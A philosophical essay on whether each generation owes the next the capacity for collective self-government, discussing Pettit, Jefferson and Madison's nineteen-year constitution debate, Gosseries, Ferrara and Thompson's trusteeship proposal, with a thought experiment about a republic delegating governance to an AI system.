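# Collective self-government as something each generation owes the next

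## What collective self-government is, and what it would mean to owe it

A people governs itself collectively when it makes the rules and decisions that bind it and can change them. The term "collective self-government" only partly overlaps with "democracy". Beckman (2021), in *Democracy*, distinguishes two meanings of the latter: a set of political institutions and an ideal of collective self-rule. Collective self-government is the ideal. Elections and parliaments are means to it, and a country can keep these institutions after losing much of its self-government.

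Philosophers have long asked what living people owe to those who come after them. Much of the work surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* concerns living conditions: how much to save, how fast to use up natural resources, and what level of well-being to secure. There is also a political question. If a generation could leave its descendants richer, healthier and better governed than any people before them, but with no say in that government, would the descendants have a complaint?

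### The parts of self-government

Self-government has several parts. Citizens take part in decisions by voting, arguing or standing for office. They control the people who decide on their behalf. They can contest decisions with a real chance of getting them changed. And they can alter the arrangement itself, including the rules about who decides.

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, sorts a people's control over its government into three kinds. Selectional control is control over who takes office, usually through elections. Contestatory control needs free speech and association, information about how the government is performing, and ways to challenge it through the courts, the media and street protest. Disciplinary control weakens the government's ability to resist the people. It includes the rule of law, checks and balances, entrenched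 rights, and a requirement that officials justify laws by considerations that all sides accept as relevant. Pettit adds that the people must be able to amend this whole framework, within limits that stop any group from using an amendment to shut others out, such as requiring a supermajority in a referendum.

A society can have some of these powers and lack others, as several cases in Lovett and Zuehl's *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* show. If village elders rule only as long as the community accepts them, people control who governs but may have no influence over any particular policy. Under a lottocracy, which picks legislators by lottery from all citizens, a tiny fraction of citizens take part fully and the rest have no influence on the law. If nobody can amend the constitution, voters can choose only within terms set by people who are now dead. Whether a people governs itself is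 therefore usually a matter of degree, and depends on which of these powers one has in mind.

Collective self-government is also something nobody can have alone, unlike an education or an inheritance. Denise Réaume coined the term "participatory goods" for goods that people can enjoy only by taking part with others, a usage that Goemans adopts in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*. Lovett and Zuehl give the example of a jazz quartet. Each player wants the four of them to play something beautiful, each has a part, and when the drummer changes tempo the clarinetist follows. A brilliant solo career would not make up for never having played in a group. In the same way, a citizen who chooses her career, marries well and grows rich may still have had no part in shaping the laws she lives under, and more private success would not give her one. How much she is missing depends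 on why self-government is worth having.

### Three reasons to value it

The plainest reason to pass on self-government is that it produces good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* collects the main versions of this argument. John Stuart Mill held that giving each subject a share of power forces rulers to consider a wider range of interests. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democratic country with a relatively free press. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently, vote sincerely and are each a little more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows. Critics answer that real voters copy and persuade one another and share the same biases, and Plato thought that popular rule undermines the expertise that good government needs.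 Pure instrumentalists hold that only arguments of this sort, for and against, count. One of their reasons is that power over another person must be justified by that person's interests or rights, so only the quality of the decisions can justify any distribution of power. On this view, there is reason to pass on self-government only while it has the advantage in results, and if another form of rule did reliably better, the same argument would favor that form instead.

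Freedom from domination is a reason that good results do not cancel. In Pettit's 1997 definition, which Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, takes as her starting point, one person has dominating power over another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. The first person has the capacity to interfere with the second.
2. The first person can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would fall on choices that the second person is in a position to make.

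The capacity to interfere has to be ready for use, and its holder has to know about it. Someone who doesn't realize he has a gun in his bag dominates nobody. "Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled rather than random, so a ruler whose every move is predictable may still hold arbitrary power. None of the conditions requires actual interference.

Republicans' favorite example, the slave with a kindly master, illustrates that last feature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the law lets the master treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, but he mostly leaves them alone. Republicans find it absurd to call these slaves freer than a cruel master's, or to say that a slave grows freer as he learns to stay on his master's good side, yet both would follow if freedom were just the absence of interference. The slave does what he wants only with his master's permission. A kinder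 master would improve his life but not make him free. That would require changing the laws or customs to reduce the master's power over him. Republicans likewise consider a colony unfree even if its imperial ruler hardly governs it.

People can hand a decision to someone else without being dominated by them. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can then refuse her the key, but only on terms she set. Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Bob would dominate her if he kept the key out of paternal concern and not because of her instructions. The US Congress likewise gives the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, wide discretion. On the republican view, this does not make Americans less free, provided the bank stays answerable for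 the goals it is there to serve.

Jeremy Waldron, whom Gädeke quotes, disputes the claim that an unused power takes freedom away. He argues that what matters is the prospect of interference, and that we talk about capacities only to work out how probable it is. If so, a ruler who was certain never to interfere badly would pose no problem of freedom. Republicans reply that two people may face the same low odds of interference, one because her master is good-hearted and the other because the law protects her, and that only the second has no master.

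Simpson's own objection is that a people strong enough to hold its government in check is also strong enough, if its members join forces, to crush any single citizen, so on Pettit's definition everyone is dominated by somebody. Pettit answers that the people could unite that broadly only around complaints against the government. Simpson is not persuaded, and concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's civic virtue. This is a problem for republicans, because if the good character of the powerful can count toward the freedom of the weak, it is harder to maintain that a person with a kindly master is unfree.

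Participation, or joint authorship, gives a reason to value collective self-government that would remain even if nobody ruled over anybody else. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a reliable deity who creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. Replacing the legislature with it would do a great deal of good. No citizen would rule over another, since all would be equally powerless, and Lovett and Zuehl think an algorithm is not the kind of thing that can coerce anyone. But they think the citizens would still lose joint authorship, the relation in which members of a group can each count a decision as something they made together. People care about having chosen their own partner or career, apart from how well the choice turns out, and Lovett and Zuehl think the same holds for the laws people share.

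An obvious objection is that one voter among millions decides nothing. Lovett and Zuehl reply that no member of the quartet controls the music either. They concede more to the objection that outvoted citizens author nothing. Citizens who lose a vote do have less self-rule on that issue, but they may still share authorship of the policy's general character with the winners. For example, both sides may together author a public health service while disagreeing about its exact budget.

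Stilz reaches a related view in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) by considering the end of empire. On an instrumentalist theory, justice required decolonization because the imperial powers governed their subjects unjustly, which gives no ground for objecting to a just empire. She prefers an account based on people's "maker" interests, their interests in taking part in shared political projects that they value. Pettit, by contrast, treats the participatory ideal of ancient Athens as a rival to republicanism in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Republicanism* (2003), and values active citizens for keeping watch on those in power. The two views diverge over the deity's algorithm, where Lovett and Zuehl rely heavily on a sense of loss. Someone who does not feel that loss, or who has lived under a very bad legislature, can fairly ask for more argument.

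### What one generation could owe another

A generation is a set of people born at around the same time. Two generations overlap if some of their members are alive together, as parents and children are. Overlapping generations can bargain, outvote each other and look after each other in turn. Generations that do not overlap cannot cooperate with each other, and only the earlier one has power over the other. For example, people alive today can narrow the choices of those who will be alive in 300 years, who can do nothing comparable in return.

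A duty of justice differs from generosity because the people it is owed to have a claim to what is owed. If self-government were only a gift, the living could leave something else instead, and their heirs would have no grievance. If later citizens have a claim to govern themselves, a generation that takes that power away wrongs them, however generous it has been in other respects. It is an open question whether extra wealth could ever make up for it.

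Whether people who do not yet exist can have claims on anyone depends on what it takes to have a right. Philosophers who hold the will theory say that a right-holder must be able to exercise the right, by demanding or waiving its enforcement. Remote descendants can do neither against people long dead, so on this theory the living have no duties of justice toward them. Under the interest theory, a right need only protect some interest of the person who has it. Most philosophers who take this view argue, as Iñigo González-Ricoy does in *Democracy and Future Generations* on the Blog of the APA, that future people have no rights today but will have them once born, and that those rights already limit what the living may do.

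The non-identity problem is harder to answer. Large policies affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange program, which more than 15 million people have joined since 1987, may have led to over a million births. A new form of government would presumably affect who is born far more than a student exchange does. Someone born under it cannot easily say that it made her worse off, since without it she would probably not exist. González-Ricoy mentions one way out, which is to assign rights to future persons as a type rather than as particular individuals. The claim would then be that whoever is a citizen in 60 years should be able to share in governing.

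Descendants could not claim joint authorship itself from their ancestors, because they have to do the authoring themselves. Ancestors can leave them the legal powers, working institutions and the knowledge of how to run them. In this spirit, the political theorist Dennis Thompson has proposed that each generation act as trustee of the democratic process. The duty does not obviously depend on what the heirs will do with what they are left. Lovett and Zuehl note that parents may owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions even when the children's aims are not authentically their own.

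### A republic that hands over its government

Suppose the citizens of a republic vote, in a fair referendum, to give the national budget, public procurement and the drafting of laws to an AI system. Hospital waiting times fall, contracts no longer go to ministers' relatives, the deficit shrinks, and every other outcome that anyone measures improves. Sixty years later, a woman who voted at 20 is 80, and nearly everyone of working age was born after the referendum, so most of the people living under the arrangement did not choose it. Their inheritance could take any of three forms.

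**(a) They can take the powers back, and they know how to use them.** Parliament could end the arrangement with an ordinary vote, and enough people can draw up a budget or draft a statute for that to be practical. This is delegation, and the AI, like Bob, holds the key on someone else's terms. By Pettit's test the citizens have no master. But they have not governed in these areas for 60 years, and on Lovett and Zuehl's account people who stay out of politics miss the good of self-government even when nothing prevents them from joining in. Does a generation give its successors what it owes them if they have the power to govern but never use it?

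**(b) They can take the powers back on paper, but nobody knows how to govern.** The law still allows it, but the last official who had put a budget together died years ago, and the schools that trained civil servants have closed. Pettit holds that freedom in a choice presupposes the capacity to make it, so someone who cannot take an option is not even a candidate for being free to take it. However, no one took anything from these citizens by force, and they could perhaps learn to govern, given enough time and some serious mistakes. Have they lost self-government or merely let it lapse? If they have lost it, did the voters in the referendum wrong them, or did every later cohort that let the skills disappear?

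**(c) They cannot take the powers back.** No vote, court or protest could now remove the system, which goes on governing well. Its subjects partly resemble the kindly master's slaves, but it is unclear whether an AI system has a will of its own for anyone to be subject to, and the arrangement began with a free vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, some philosophers think that a political community may use its right of self-determination to set up institutions that are not democratic. Could the voters use that right on behalf of grandchildren who would never have it themselves? And if the grandchildren are safer, healthier and richer than they would have been under their own government, what is their complaint?

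## Jefferson's proposal that constitutions expire every nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law lapses after 19 years. His proposal came close to ensuring that no law would outlive the people who made it, in which case each generation could be sure of governing itself. Jefferson was then the American minister in Paris, where the revolutionaries were drafting a constitution. Madison had been a leading framer of the US Constitution, which had come into force only that spring.

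### From debts to constitutions

Jefferson's argument starts from a premise he took to be self-evident, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use a thing and enjoy what it yields without owning it. When a man dies, his right to his land ends, and his son can inherit it or his creditor can take it only under the laws of their society. If the dead man had a natural right to pledge the land, he could spend several generations' income from it in his lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

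Jefferson thought the same holds for a whole society, because a group has no rights beyond those of its members. Sons pay their fathers' debts because the society they both belong to can require it, but no such authority exists over two successive generations. He wrote that under natural law they are related as "one independant nation to another".

Jefferson applied this to France. Suppose Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took all the country's rent. Would the French of 1789 have to leave and hand the country to the Genoese? Or suppose Louis XV's generation had borrowed money to eat and drink, paid no interest for 19 years, and left its successors to pay 12⅝ percent a year forever. (A 5 percent loan costs roughly that much each year once 19 years of unpaid interest have been added to the principal.) He thought the successors would owe nothing in either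 case.

Jefferson extends this argument to constitutions. The living have the use of the earth and are masters of their own persons, he reasons, and government deals only with persons and property. A law therefore loses its authority once the people who gave it that authority are gone, and enforcing a constitution beyond that point is "an act of force, and not of right".

The comparison of generations to nations is the weakest part of Jefferson's argument. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, points out that a nation can have a territory to itself, whereas a generation always shares its time with others. Nations can also retaliate against each other. Gosseries (2015), in *Les générations, le fleuve et l'océan*, offers a closer comparison with nations along a river, where the country upstream can pollute the water of the country downstream, which cannot do the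 same in return.

### Working out the nineteen years

To find out how long a generation lasts, Jefferson first imagined one whose members are all born on the same day, come of age together at 21, and die together 34 years later, the average remaining lifespan that mortality records of the time gave for people who had reached 21. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Because real people come of age and die every day, he then set the end point at the moment when a majority of the adults alive at the signing of a contract have died.

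Jefferson took his figures from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which recorded 23,994 deaths by age. If 23,994 people were born every year and died at the ages in the table, the population would stay at 617,703, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. He then calculated how long it would take for half of those adults to die.

After *t* years, the surviving original adults are the people aged over 21 + *t*. Since the population's size and age distribution stay constant, there are as many people above that age as there were at the start. Half of the original adults are therefore dead when 21 + *t* reaches the median adult age. Jefferson's figure for *t* was 18 years and 8 months, which implies a median adult age of 39 years and 8 months. He rounded *t* up to 19 years.

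Jefferson's figure of nineteen years depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to exactly 80, adults would be spread evenly between 21 and 80, their median age would be 50½, and constitutions would last 29½ years.

### Why not just repeal bad laws?

Jefferson thought laws should expire even though the living can repeal any law they dislike. One could object that the power of repeal means an old law binds only people who are content with it. Jefferson replied that anyone who offers repeal as an equivalent to expiry already admits that the living have the right to end old laws. He also argued that the two are not equivalent, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests lead representatives astray. A law can therefore remain in force even though most people would vote against it.

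The case against relying on repeal is the most durable argument in the letter. It does not depend on natural rights, only on the observation that inertia favors existing arrangements. Laws that last until repealed can stay in force through inertia long after the people who made them have died, whereas laws that expire unless renewed remain only if the living choose to keep them.

Three years earlier, in 1786, Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, had proposed that laws last 30 years, his estimate of a generation. He argued that people who will not live forever have no right to decide how others govern themselves. He made an exception for contracts that a legislature signs on the people's behalf, such as Pennsylvania's charter for the Bank of North America. A later assembly could not cancel one alone, he argued, because the other party also had rights. Scholars often attribute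 similar views to the Marquis de Condorcet. At Condorcet's request, Paine wrote a set of answers on government in 1792, which suggested reviewing a constitution as often as every seven years.

### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790. He called the idea a great one but argued against most of it.

Madison argued that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, their title extends only to the earth in its natural state. The dead made the improvements, and people who enjoy them take on an obligation in return. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling a conquest, benefit the unborn as much as the living, and 19 years may be too short to pay them off. Madison thought the American debt of his own day was one of these. His rule was that the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced to them.

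On debt, this is better than Jefferson's rule. It still cancels the loan that Louis XV's generation spent on food and drink, but it lets people borrow for a harbor that will last a century. It applies much less well to constitutions, because a country can finish repaying what it owes for a harbor, while obedience to a founder has no end date. A good constitution may well be an improvement left by the dead, which gives the living a reason to keep it, but not obviously a duty to do so.

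Madison's practical objections are stronger. If a government had to be renewed by a fixed date and wasn't, the country would have no government. Constant revision would breed factions and deprive the government of the respect that comes with age. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse too, and property would lose value as the deadline approached. Jefferson had argued that obstacles can stop a majority from repealing a bad law, but Madison replied that the same obstacles could stop it from renewing a good one, which would lead to anarchy. These objections apply to automatic expiry and have less force against a scheduled review that leaves the old constitution in place until the people adopt a new one.

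Madison's last argument is that people tacitly consent to established laws when they don't openly object. Silence is poor evidence of what people want, especially where amendments need large majorities. But Madison also thought that majority rule itself rests on an agreement, one that people who come of age later never made. Unless silence can count as assent, he argued, majority decisions would not bind newcomers until each of them expressly agreed to majority rule.

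*Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* (2016) makes a related objection to the 19-year scheme, which is that two groups would still live under laws they had not consented to: people who reach voting age after the constitution's renewal, and people who never agreed to let the majority decide. By Jefferson's arithmetic, the first group is large. Someone who turned 21 the day after a vote would wait until 40 for the next one, and by then half of all adults would have come of age since the last. If the constitution had passed narrowly, only about a quarter of the adults then living under it would have voted for it. The objection defeats the scheme if the aim was to govern everyone by consent, but it matters less if the aim was to give people a regular and realistic chance to change their rules.

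### Expiry or review

Two devices come from this exchange. A sunset clause makes a provision lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. A periodic convention lets the people reconsider the constitution on a set date, though it can stay in force unless they change it. About 14 American states regularly ask their voters whether to call a convention, and Fiji's 1990 constitution required a review every ten years.

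Jefferson's proposal addresses a worry about generational sovereignty, a generation's power to live under rules of its own choosing. This differs from the worry that old rules stop fitting new circumstances. Even if the founders' rules suited their great-grandchildren perfectly, the great-grandchildren would not have chosen them and might be unable to change them. Vague wording lets judges adapt a constitution by reading it in new ways, but it gives later citizens little more control.

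Sunset clauses are a poor fit for policies that take longer than their term to work. A limit on carbon emissions or a program of basic research succeeds only if people expect it to last, because few will make sacrifices for a policy that may expire first. A fixed expiry date also restricts the people it is meant to free, since citizens who like their constitution must still rebuild it on a schedule their grandparents set. Scheduled conventions share some of this problem, and they may attract less thought and energy than conventions that citizens have campaigned for. But if the old constitution stays in force unless a well-run convention and a referendum replace it, there is no interregnum, and each generation still gets at least one serious opportunity to change it. On balance, that seems the better way to keep what was right in the 19-year proposal.

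Some constitutional theorists would say that hard-to-amend rules need not expire, because a people can bind itself. This argument works only for the generation that adopted the rules, since later generations never agreed to be bound. Suppose a man going out drinking gives a friend his phone and asks the friend to stop him from calling his ex-wife. When the friend later refuses to return it, he is following the man's own instructions. A constitution that citizens adopt after long and inclusive debate might restrain those same citizens in a similar way when their judgment is worse.

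### Does a constitution belong to the living?

Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, distinguishes three notions of a generation's sovereignty, among them jurisdictional sovereignty and effective political sovereignty. Broadly, the first is the authority to make rules, and the second is real power over what happens. A generation could have the first but little of the second if it inherited a constitution it could amend by a simple majority, along with debts so heavy that it could afford almost none of the policies it wanted. Gosseries argues that most proposals for institutions to protect future generations would share effective sovereignty more fairly, while restricting the jurisdiction of the living only a little.

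A deeper dispute concerns who the sovereign is. On what the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara calls the serial view, each generation takes over the constitution as a new owner takes over a house, free to alter it regardless of what previous owners did. He prefers a sequential view, on which the constitution belongs to a people that includes past, present and future generations, and the living are only one segment of it. In *Intergenerational Reciprocity and Sequential Democratic Sovereignty*, Ferrara (2025) uses a principle of "vertical reciprocity" to support the claim that a constitution's essential elements are implicitly beyond amendment. The principle requires terms that all generations of the people, as free and equal, could presumably accept.

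Ferrara asks readers to imagine six generations in a row that each overhaul the system, for example from presidential to parliamentary government or from two chambers to one. He thinks such a country no longer has a real constitution, and that the serial view cannot explain what is illegitimate about it. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, replies that so much upheaval may be wasteful or leave a country without a stable identity, but it is not illegitimate. One could as easily imagine six generations that keep a terrible system because the first one chose it. He adds that written constitutions last less than 20 years on average, and that a constitution can still outrank ordinary law while it is in force.

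He makes two positive arguments. The first is that a later decision replaces an earlier one, as when someone revises her instructions for her own medical care. The second is that people should have power over decisions roughly in proportion to how much the decisions affect them, so the dead should have none.

The sequential view depends on a people existing across time. Ferrara (2024), in *The Sequential Texture of Democracy*, answers critics who call "the people" a fiction by pointing to soccer teams, which win and lose as teams. He also imagines a despot who writes a just constitution, then uses revisionist historians and AI-assisted techniques to convince later generations that their ancestors helped make it. Most observers would hesitate to call the result a legitimate democracy, because the story of its founding is false. Both examples are good, but neither settles the dispute. A club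 can be the same club it was in 1950 without its 1950 players having a say in today's lineup. And a defender of the serial view can say that the despot's subjects need a free choice of their own constitution now, whoever wrote the old one.

*Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression* raises the further difficulty that people who do not yet exist cannot be parties to a reciprocal agreement. The living can therefore take on obligations toward them but cannot bind them to do anything in return. The jazz quartet in Lovett and Zuehl's example could make music together because each player adjusted to the others, but the dead cannot adjust to anyone.

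Under the serial view, however, a generation free to do whatever it likes with its constitution could abolish elections for good, leaving the next without the freedom it had enjoyed itself. Gosseries argues that justice requires each generation to pass on decision-making processes and fundamental rights. There may even be a case for making these somewhat hard to change, though later generations need not feel bound to keep them as they are. The word "usufruct" already suggests a similar limit, since it means a right to use and benefit from property without destroying it.

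### Can anyone rule people they will never meet?

Ludvig Beckman rejects the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that the dead can rule the living. In a passage that Gosseries quotes, he argues that later people are free to change the laws they inherit, and that "Only the future can enforce the law on the future." If he is right, the idea of one people holding legal power over a later one is incoherent.

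Gosseries argues that the dead do not rule the living, even though they leave them rules, because ruling means enforcing rules as well as making them. He draws a comparison with laws that reach across borders. France can make it a crime for a French citizen to do something abroad, and can punish him when he comes home or seize the property he left behind. A past generation can do neither to a future one. If Armenia passed a law in 2021 that required a special commemoration in 2115, and Armenians repealed it in 2114, the legislators who passed it could do nothing about it.

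Defenders of the opposite view reply that the dead can act through intermediaries. If a company's senior management forbids bathroom visits outside scheduled breaks and a line manager enforces the ban, the workers are subject to senior management even though they never meet it. Likewise, citizens are subject to the founders when the founders wrote rules to guide later generations, and later judges and police treat those rules as binding and have the power to enforce them. This differs from mere influence, such as that of the QWERTY keyboard's inventor, who shaped how millions of people type without giving them orders.

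According to the same reply, the fact that the living could all stop obeying does not show that the past has no authority over them. Every line manager in the company could stop obeying too, but senior management can still have authority while they comply. Stopping would also be difficult, because courts and businesses build on old laws, and a judge who ignored the constitution while acting alone would face other officials who still followed it. Subjection to the past is then a matter of degree, stronger where a constitution is rigid and judges follow the founders' intentions, and weaker where amendment is easy.

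The company comparison is inexact because senior managers can dismiss a line manager who disobeys and can change their orders, while dead founders can do neither. The defenders accept that this makes the power of the dead weaker, but the sceptic can go further and say that the living hold all the power and merely coordinate around an old text.

It is hard to see how to decide between these descriptions, but under either one, an inherited rule can in practice be very hard to get rid of, even when nobody living would have chosen it.

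Gosseries agrees that earlier generations can lock later ones in. Destroying an island keeps people off it more reliably than any law against landing there, and may affect them far more. The German Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about the country's climate law in March 2021. It found that by allowing high emissions until 2030, the law left so few options afterward that it already had an effect resembling interference with later freedom.

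The sceptics' argument also depends on the assumption that enforcement always needs living people who could refuse. A device that kept detecting and punishing breaches after its makers had died, and that nobody alive could switch off, would contradict this assumption. Writers on both sides have regarded such a device as far-fetched or have compared it to the judges and officials who already carry out old instructions. The comparison is imperfect, because judges can change their minds.

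### Do the living dominate posterity?

In a parallel dispute, some philosophers argue that people alive today dominate future generations, in Pettit's sense, by causing long-term climate change. In *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, Katz (2017) tests this claim against the theories of Pettit and Frank Lovett. Katz distinguishes an "outcome" conception of domination from a "relational" one and finds that both can coherently apply between people whose lives never overlap, but only with definitions and moral assumptions that differ from Pettit's and Lovett's.

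Pettit's definition of domination is hard to apply across distant generations because it requires a capacity to interfere in choices that the other person is in a position to make. While the living have that capacity, their remote descendants cannot yet choose anything, and by the time they can, the people who had power over them are dead. This timing may not matter much if domination is a matter of how people's lives turn out, since we can still ask how far their options depended on a power they never controlled. But if domination is a relation between two parties, we need to explain how it can hold when one of them is always absent.

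A slave whose master dies is still unfree if the overseers continue to carry out orders the master left. He no longer has to flatter the master, as he had reason to do even if the master was kindly, just as nobody has to flatter an ancestor. But he now has a complaint against the overseers, who could stop, and he may also have one against the master, who arranged things so that the slave would have no say after the master's death.

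People not yet born cannot vote to prevent such an arrangement. Gosseries concludes that future people cannot take part in today's decisions, however much those decisions affect them. But the living can recognize duties of justice toward them and enforce those duties on one another.

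## Thompson's proposal that each generation act as trustee of democracy

Dennis Thompson argued in *Representing Future Generations* (2010) that present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process and hand it on in good enough order for future citizens to govern themselves. Political theorists usually use "trustee" for a representative who follows her own judgment of what is good for her constituents. Thompson's trustees have the narrower job of looking after the process, and they leave later people to work out what is good for themselves. Jefferson wanted to protect each generation's sovereignty by clearing away old rules, whereas Thompson's proposal requires the living to pass on a working democratic process.

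### Why democracies favor the present

Thompson offers trusteeship as a remedy for "presentism", his word for a bias in the laws toward people alive now. He traces this bias to four sources, beginning with human nature. Most people care more about what is near in time than about what is distant, and a government that responds to its citizens will reflect this preference. The preference need not come from selfishness, since people also neglect their own future interests.

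Democratic theory also offers a justification for favoring present citizens. One argument for giving citizens a say, which goes back to Aristotle, is that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches. Representatives who accept this argument will listen to the people who feel a law's effects, which leaves out those not yet born.

Elected officials also hold office for a limited time, so even well-meaning ones look for policies that show results before they leave. Long-term commitments then depend on the next election. Santos Campos (2024), in *The Semi-Future Democracy*, gives the example of the Paris climate agreement. The United States announced in 2017 that it would leave, and rejoined in February 2021 under a new president. (It began to withdraw again in 2025, after another change of president.)

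The last source is the political weight of older people, who are numerous in most modern democracies. US Social Security, for example, pays today's pensions largely out of today's taxes. Thompson points out that at any given moment it takes money from the young, and commits children who cannot yet vote, for the sake of people who are old now. It looks like provision for the future because everyone who lives long enough grows old, but he thinks the young cannot expect a proportionate return.

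These sources explain why democracies neglect later generations, but they don't show that other governments neglect them less. Santos Campos cites figures that Roman Krznaric compiled from an index of how well countries provide for later generations. Democracies averaged 60 points and autocracies 42, and 21 of the 25 highest scorers were democracies. Democracies also tend to be richer, which may account for some of the gap. Santos Campos warns against resting the case for democracy on such numbers, because an autocracy that committed itself to long-term goals might do better. Thompson also sees a benefit in democracies' attention to the living, which makes them less willing than other regimes to sacrifice a whole generation to some distant utopia.

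Presentism can also damage democracy itself. A working democracy depends on customs and informal norms that develop slowly, and Thompson fears that once citizens lose confidence in their form of government, it may be impossible to restore. Leaving later generations more wealth and better technology would not repair this damage.

### What uncertainty supports

Thompson thinks that when the living don't know what later generations will want, they have a reason to protect those generations' power to decide. An aunt who can't tell whether her niece would prefer a bicycle or a guitar does well to give her money, and a democratic process is similarly useful to people whose wants are hard to predict. People commonly cite this ignorance as an excuse for ignoring distant generations, who may not care for national parks or have any use for renewable fuels. Thompson replies that some guesses are safe,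 since people will presumably not want to live with toxic chemicals, foul air and chronic disease.

This is a good argument against planning later people's lives for them. It is weaker as an argument for democracy, because a conscientious ruler could survey them every year once they are alive and adjust her policies to the answers. Thompson needs a further premise to rule her out. He holds that the question of who should have a voice is separate from the question of what justice or social utility requires, and comes before it. Some disputes don't depend on either justice or social utility, and reasonable people disagree about both. He also says that democratic autonomy should sometimes prevail even when the right answer is clear. Only this last claim excludes the conscientious ruler, and he does little to defend it. A defense would have to appeal to the value of freedom from domination or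 of joint authorship.

### Competent control

Trustees must protect citizens' "competent control" over their collective decisions. Thompson does not want to maximize popular control as such, because that would prevent earlier majorities from placing any constraints on later ones, even constraints the later ones would have welcomed. He also thinks popular control is valuable only to the extent that it expresses a genuine will rather than passing impulses or uninformed preferences. A majority is competent when it can reach a sufficiently settled and informed judgment, and the living may bind their successors only where this is necessary to make those successors competent.

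Protection for a free press would pass this test because voters need information, while a ban on ever changing the electoral system would fail it. The test also applies to losses that don't involve a change in the law. A people can have full legal control and still lack competence if it has no reliable news and no officials who know how to draw up a budget.

The principle comes in two versions. The less demanding one requires present citizens to leave their successors at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as they have themselves. It adapts John Locke's condition that anyone who takes land from the common stock must leave "enough and as good" for others. The more demanding version requires present citizens to increase their successors' control as much as they can without reducing their own. Thompson does not choose between them, though he concedes that the more demanding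 version may require too much.

Suppose a country's politicians have drawn the electoral districts so that one party nearly always wins. Under "enough and as good", its citizens may leave these districts to the next generation unchanged, but the maximizing version requires them to redraw the districts if they can, because fair districts would give later voters more control without reducing present voters' control.

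Another weakness of "enough and as good" is that each generation's duty depends on how much control it enjoys. If one generation lets the process decay, the next owes its successors only what is left. After several such lapses, a country could have very little self-government, and its citizens would do nothing wrong by passing on only that. The maximizing version avoids this problem because it requires a generation that inherits a weak democracy to try to improve it.

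### Can a duty to a process avoid the non-identity problem?

The non-identity problem, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is also a difficulty for the duty Thompson proposes. The problem is that large policies change who is born. Suppose a country decides in 2030 to burn its fuel reserves quickly. The decision affects which couples meet and when they have children, so different people are born. Clara, born in 2170, is poorer than the people who would have lived in her place if the country had conserved its fuel. But her life is worth living, and she would never have existed without the decision, so it is hard to say that it harmed her or anyone else of her time.

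If the country had abolished elections in 2030, Clara would likewise owe her existence to the decision that left her without a vote.

Thompson's solution resembles the one González-Ricoy mentions, since it also doesn't tie the duty to particular individuals. The citizens of 2170, whoever they turn out to be, should have a voice in making the laws that bind them. One can judge whether the people of 2030 did their part by looking at the institutions they left, without comparing Clara's life with a life she might have had.

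This avoids the problem, but it gives political institutions no advantage over anything else, because a duty to leave enough fuel for whoever is alive in 2170 doesn't refer to particular people either. Thompson also complains that utilitarian goals, which aim at the greatest total welfare, give citizens little motive to act because they are detached from identifiable people, but a duty to a process is just as detached. Trustees normally have beneficiaries who can take them to court, but if no particular person is worse off when the living break this duty, it is hard to see to whom they owe it.

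A complaint about freedom may withstand the non-identity problem better than one about harm. A woman born into slavery might exist only because a trader sold both her parents to the same plantation. She would owe her existence to slavery, but nobody would conclude that her owner may keep her. She can object to his power over her without claiming that she would otherwise have had a better life. If Clara's complaint about having no vote is of this kind, it also withstands the problem, at least as a complaint against whoever rules her in 2170.

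It is less clear whether she can also complain about the people of 2030. Santos Campos suggests testing such claims by looking backward, since the living are the future people of the past. We can ask whether medieval landlords dominated us, or whether past dictators represented us when they spoke for their nation's future. He reports that his students often disagree about such questions even when they all agree that we have moral duties to future people. The difficulty does not arise for children who are already alive when a government abolishes elections. They would have existed anyway, and some of them will live under the new arrangement for 80 years or more.

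### Rawls and what saving is for

John Rawls approached the same subject by asking how much each generation should save. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed that just principles are those people would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides who they are and which generation they belong to. This works badly for saving because, as Brian Barry objected in a passage that Thompson quotes, the choosers cannot change the past, so they gain nothing by agreeing to save unless they happen to care about their descendants. Even then, their concern fades with each generation. Rawls later added the condition that they must want all previous generations to have followed the principle they choose. Roughly, a generation should save as much as it would have wanted its predecessors to save.

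According to Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, Rawls distinguished two stages of saving. A society must save until it is wealthy enough to secure just institutions and the fundamental liberties. After that it may save more but does not have to. The capital it builds up and preserves includes machinery, natural resources and knowledge, and also well-functioning political institutions.

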